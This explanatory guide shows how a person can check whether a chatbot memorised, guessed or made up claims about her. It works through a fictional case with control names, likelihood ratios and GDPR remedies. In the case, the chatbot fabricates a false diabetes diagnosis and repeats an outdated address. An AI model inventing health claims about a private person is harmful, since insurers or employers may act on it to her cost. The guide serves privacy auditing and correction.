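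False memorised claims and population guesses call for the same remedies as true ones, except that a false or outdated source page also needs correcting. If the model misread accurate pages, Anna should ask for a correction to the summary, not the pages. If it made the claim up, she can ask for a block on that claim now and for a model that declines to answer when it has no information.

Before reporting the claim, Anna should save the full conversation with the date, the product and her exact questions. OpenAI has an online form for requesting the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers, where she would have to explain the error and prove her identity. Google lets users report an AI Overview with the feedback button below it. Listing each false claim in the report also creates evidence that the company knew about them, which Walters lacked.

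A changed answer doesn't prove that the correction worked. Google showed the Munich court that the disputed overviews no longer appeared, but the court still granted the injunction because nothing ruled out their return. Anna can measure the risk by asking the chatbot repeatedly, and she should vary the wording of her questions. If the chatbot still gave the false claim in 2% of answers, she would need 149 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

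Even a complete fix changes only later answers. The employer who read the old answer won't hear about the correction unless Anna or the company tells them.

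## One answer assessed claim by claim

The person, the chatbot's answers and the numbers in this case are fictional. Someone asks a chatbot with no web search or stored notes who Ewa Wilczar is. It replies that she is a woman who speaks Polish, was born on 14 March 1987, lives in Lublin and has diabetes. Ewa, who has no public profile, confirms the first three claims, but she moved from Lublin to Wrocław in 2022 and doesn't have diabetes.

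A fact-checker would pass three of the claims and fail two, but those verdicts wouldn't show where any of the claims came from. In *When the Text Is Silent*, three commercial models labelled people from short texts that sometimes left out their age, job and country. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled some of these gaps with details about a celebrity of the same name. Of those labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, although nothing in the texts supported them.

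### Preparing the tests

Ewa first writes down her true answers, including every city she has lived in, and seals the list. A colleague of the assessor then asks the chatbot about Ewa and 99 invented Polish women, repeating the question for each claim 20 times per woman. The colleague replaces the names with code numbers before grouping the answers by meaning. The assessor opens Ewa's list only after the answers have been grouped.

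*When the Text Is Silent* used four kinds of control name: the same first name with a new surname, the same surname with a new first name, the same name with one letter changed, and an unrelated name. For Ewa it is safer to leave out the one-letter changes. The chatbot might read "Ewa Wilczer" as a typo and give Ewa's real date of birth, which would make a memorised date look like a common guess.

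The questions must also leave out the fact under test. If the prompt contains a false date of birth, the chatbot may not correct it even if it has memorised the real one. The models in *When the Text Is Silent* recognised 93–99% of the 995 public figures but never gave a remembered fact when the text contradicted it.

The tests on Ewa's name produce these results:

| Claim | Base rate | Answers about invented women | 20 answers about Ewa | Likelihood ratio |
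|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Over 99% of people called Ewa | 98% | 20 woman | 1.00 / 0.98 = 1.02 |
| Speaks Polish | 97% of women with Polish names | 96% | 20 Polish | 1.00 / 0.96 = 1.04 |
| Born on 14 March 1987 | 1 in 20,000 | 0 of 1,980 | 16 this date, 4 others | 0.8 / 0.00005 = 16,000 |
| Lives in Lublin | 1.5% for Lublin or Gdynia, her two former cities | 3% for either city | 13 Lublin, 5 Warsaw, 2 Kraków | 0.6 / 0.03 = 20 |
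| Has diabetes | 8% of women | 35% | 7 diabetes, 6 high blood pressure, 4 asthma, 3 no answer | 0.35 / 0.35 = 1 |

A model that was guessing would be almost as likely to get Ewa's sex and language right as one that had information about her, so these correct answers are almost no evidence that the model did more than guess.

### The date of birth

If Ewa's age could be anywhere in a 55-year range, her date of birth is one of about 20,000 days. The 0.8 is the assumed chance that the chatbot gives the right date if it has that information, close to GPT-4o's 83% precision for famous people.

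Suppose the chatbot has the dates of birth of 1% of private people like Ewa. Of 20,000 such people, it has the dates of 200 and gives 160 of those dates correctly. It guesses for the other 19,800 and gets about one right. So about 160 of the 161 correct dates, or 99%, belong to people whose dates it has.

This result depends on the 1%. If the chatbot had the dates of 1 in 10,000 private people, a correct answer would raise the probability to only 62%. The 0.8 matters much less, since halving it would still leave the probability at about 99%.

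The invented names can't fully confirm the 1 in 20,000 figure either. No matches in 1,980 answers shows only that the rate of correct guesses is probably below about 1 in 660, even if we treat the answers as independent. The 1 in 20,000 figure assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the possible dates, but a chatbot may favour dates such as 1 January. If the rate is 1 in 660, the ratio falls to about 530 and the probability to 84%.

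Changes to how the match came about can weaken it much more:

| How the correct date came up | Chance of a match by guessing | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first answer, with no hints | 1 in 20,000 | 16,000 | 99% |
| After the prompt gave the day of the month | 1 in 660 | 530 | 84% |
| After the prompt gave the year | 1 in 365 | 290 | 75% |
| Once among 200 different dates | 1 in 100 | 100 | 50% |
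| After the prompt gave the full date | Certain | 1 | 1% |

The fourth row assumes that a chatbot that had the date would almost certainly produce it at least once in so many attempts. If Ewa reported only the successful attempt, an assessor would wrongly use the first row. The last row applies whenever the date appeared earlier in the conversation.

The 16 matching answers in the repeated test show that the date is stable, but they count as one match, not 16.

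### The old address

"Lives in Lublin" is false of Ewa today, but marking it just as wrong would discard useful evidence, because a model that memorised a page from 2019 would give her home at that time. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can have several homes or employers and that these change over time. The assessor therefore compares the answer with every city on Ewa's sealed list, not just her present one.

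A guess is more likely to match if Ewa has lived in more cities. The chatbot named Lublin or Gdynia in 3% of its answers about invented women. Assuming a 60% chance that it would name one of them if it had an old page about Ewa, the ratio is 20. If she had also lived in Warsaw, and the chatbot had named Warsaw for 40% of the invented women, a guess would match one of her former cities 43% of the time. The ratio then couldn't exceed 2.3, even if the chatbot were certain to name one of those cities when it had an old page.

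On its own, a ratio of 20 raises a 1% chance to only 17%. But the date of birth suggests the chatbot has learned something about Ewa, and a page with her date of birth, such as race results, might well give her town too. If the assessor puts the chance of that at 30% before considering the city, the ratio raises it to about 90%. The chatbot also never named Wrocław, which fits a source from before her move.

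The date and the old address therefore probably came from training data about Ewa, although the date is true and the address is now false. The 30% is a judgement, and anyone who thinks such pages rarely give a town would use a lower figure.

### The diabetes claim

The date of birth does not support the diabetes claim in the same way, since a page with race results is unlikely to list illnesses. The chatbot named diabetes in 35% of its answers about Ewa and 35% of its answers about invented women. If it had learned the claim from a page about a namesake, or from a false statement about Ewa, diabetes should have come up more often for her than for the invented women.

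Fabrication best explains the chatbot's claim that Ewa has diabetes. A guess based on population rates would be that she doesn't, since 92% of women in this example don't have the disease. The claim also fails the counterfactual test, because the chatbot made it even though Ewa doesn't have diabetes. The chatbot has made a false health claim about her, and an insurer who reads it may charge her more. It hasn't leaked her medical history, because the insurer learns nothing about her health from the answer.

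Even a correct diagnosis would not have shown a leak. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested models trained on electronic health records. The models did not clearly disclose depression more often for patients in the training data than for patients left out of it. The differences at three stages of training were +0.58, −0.47 and −1.45 percentage points, all within the margin of error.

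### The completed assessment

The strength column uses an illustrative scale from the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). On that scale, a ratio of 10 to 100 is moderate support, 100 to 1,000 moderately strong, and 10,000 to 1,000,000 very strong. ENFSI wrote the scale for evidence such as DNA and glass, and using its labels here doesn't make a chatbot test as reliable as a laboratory one.

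| Claim | Truth | Likely origin | Evidence that the chatbot had information about Ewa | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | True | Population guess | Practically none | Very low | None needed |
| Speaks Polish | True | Population guess | Practically none | Low, unless someone uses it to discriminate | Limits on such decisions |
| Born on 14 March 1987 | True | Memorised | Very strong if guesses are evenly spread, moderately strong from the controls alone | Moderate, because it could help someone impersonate her | Remove it from the training data or model, and block it meanwhile |
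| Lives in Lublin | False since 2022 | Memorised, now outdated | Moderate alone, stronger with the date | Low for most people, but it helps identify her | As for the date, and correct any source page |
| Has diabetes | False | Fabrication | None | Possibly high, if an insurer or employer believes it | Block the claim, and make the chatbot decline such questions |

Staufer and Morehouse propose a scheme that would treat the last claim differently. It would let people have memorised facts corrected or erased, but would exclude "guessed" outputs that show no stable association with the person. Ewa could then have her true date of birth erased but couldn't have the false diagnosis corrected, although it may do her more harm. The GDPR's accuracy rule has no exception for unstable outputs. In their later paper, Staufer and colleagues accept that false claims still carry risk when they are inconsistent.

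### What the assessor has to report

Another assessor could reach different results by making different choices, so the report should state them:

- the reference populations, the control names and the rule for counting two answers as the same
- the source of each assumed probability, here the 0.8, the 0.6, the 1% and the 30%, and how the conclusion changes with other values
- every prompt and the number of times the colleague asked it, including tests that found nothing
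- the model version, the settings and the date of each test
- who saw Ewa's true answers, and what happened to them afterwards

Much of this also helps with a request for erasure. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted advised recording the model version, the time, the prompts, the number of queries and how reliably the detail comes up. The lawyer also suggested saving a stable link to the output.

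#### Access to the true answers

Ewa and the assessor see the full list, but the colleague who runs the tests doesn't. Ewa only needs to say that the diabetes claim is false and doesn't have to show any medical records. After the comparison, the assessor returns or destroys the list and keeps a record of which answers matched. The published version can replace the date with "a full date of birth".

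Typing the true answers into the chatbot would give them to the company and spoil the test. Staufer and Morehouse's tool kept the full answers in the participant's browser, but it sent the person's name and the first two characters of each answer to the model provider. The participants had agreed to this, though two characters can reveal a good deal about a medical condition.

The questions can also disclose information. "Does Ewa Wilczar have diabetes?" links her name to the disease in the company's records and suggests an answer, so "What medical condition does Ewa Wilczar have?" is better.

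#### Stating the strength of the evidence

The report should keep the likelihood ratio separate from the probability that the chatbot memorised the fact. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, warns against confusing the two. For Ewa's date, the assessor could write:

The chatbot is at least several hundred times more likely to give the correct date if it had the date than if it guessed. If we assume it has the dates of 1% of private people, the probability that it had hers is between 84% and 99%.

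The wording gives a range because the controls couldn't confirm the higher ratio. The Forensic Science Regulator likewise advises experts with limited data to report only the order of magnitude.

#### When the origin remains undecided

Suppose that Ewa's old home had been Warsaw, and that the chatbot named it in 60% of its answers about her and 40% of its answers about invented women. With 0.6 as the assumed chance of naming it from memory, the ratio would be only 1.5. The assessor could then write:

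The chatbot correctly named a city where Ms Wilczar used to live, but it often names the same city for invented women. The tests do not show whether it had information about her or guessed.

"Memorisation cannot be ruled out" would be a poor substitute because it is true of nearly every correct answer and readers may take it as an accusation. "The chatbot guessed" would be just as misleading, since a ratio of 1.5 doesn't favour guessing. The assessor should also write "I found no page with her address" rather than "no such page existed".

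Sometimes the assessor can't estimate a ratio, for example because the company has withdrawn the model. In such cases, ENFSI advises making no assessment of the strength of the evidence. The report can still list the possible origins, as long as it doesn't rank them.

Ewa can complain without knowing how the chatbot came to name the city, because she can still show that the city is out of date. She can ask the company to correct the claim and to block it in the meantime. Under the GDPR, the company normally has a month to respond and can extend this by two more, as Staufer notes. If the company argues that the chatbot guessed, she can ask for the training records or test results that support this.
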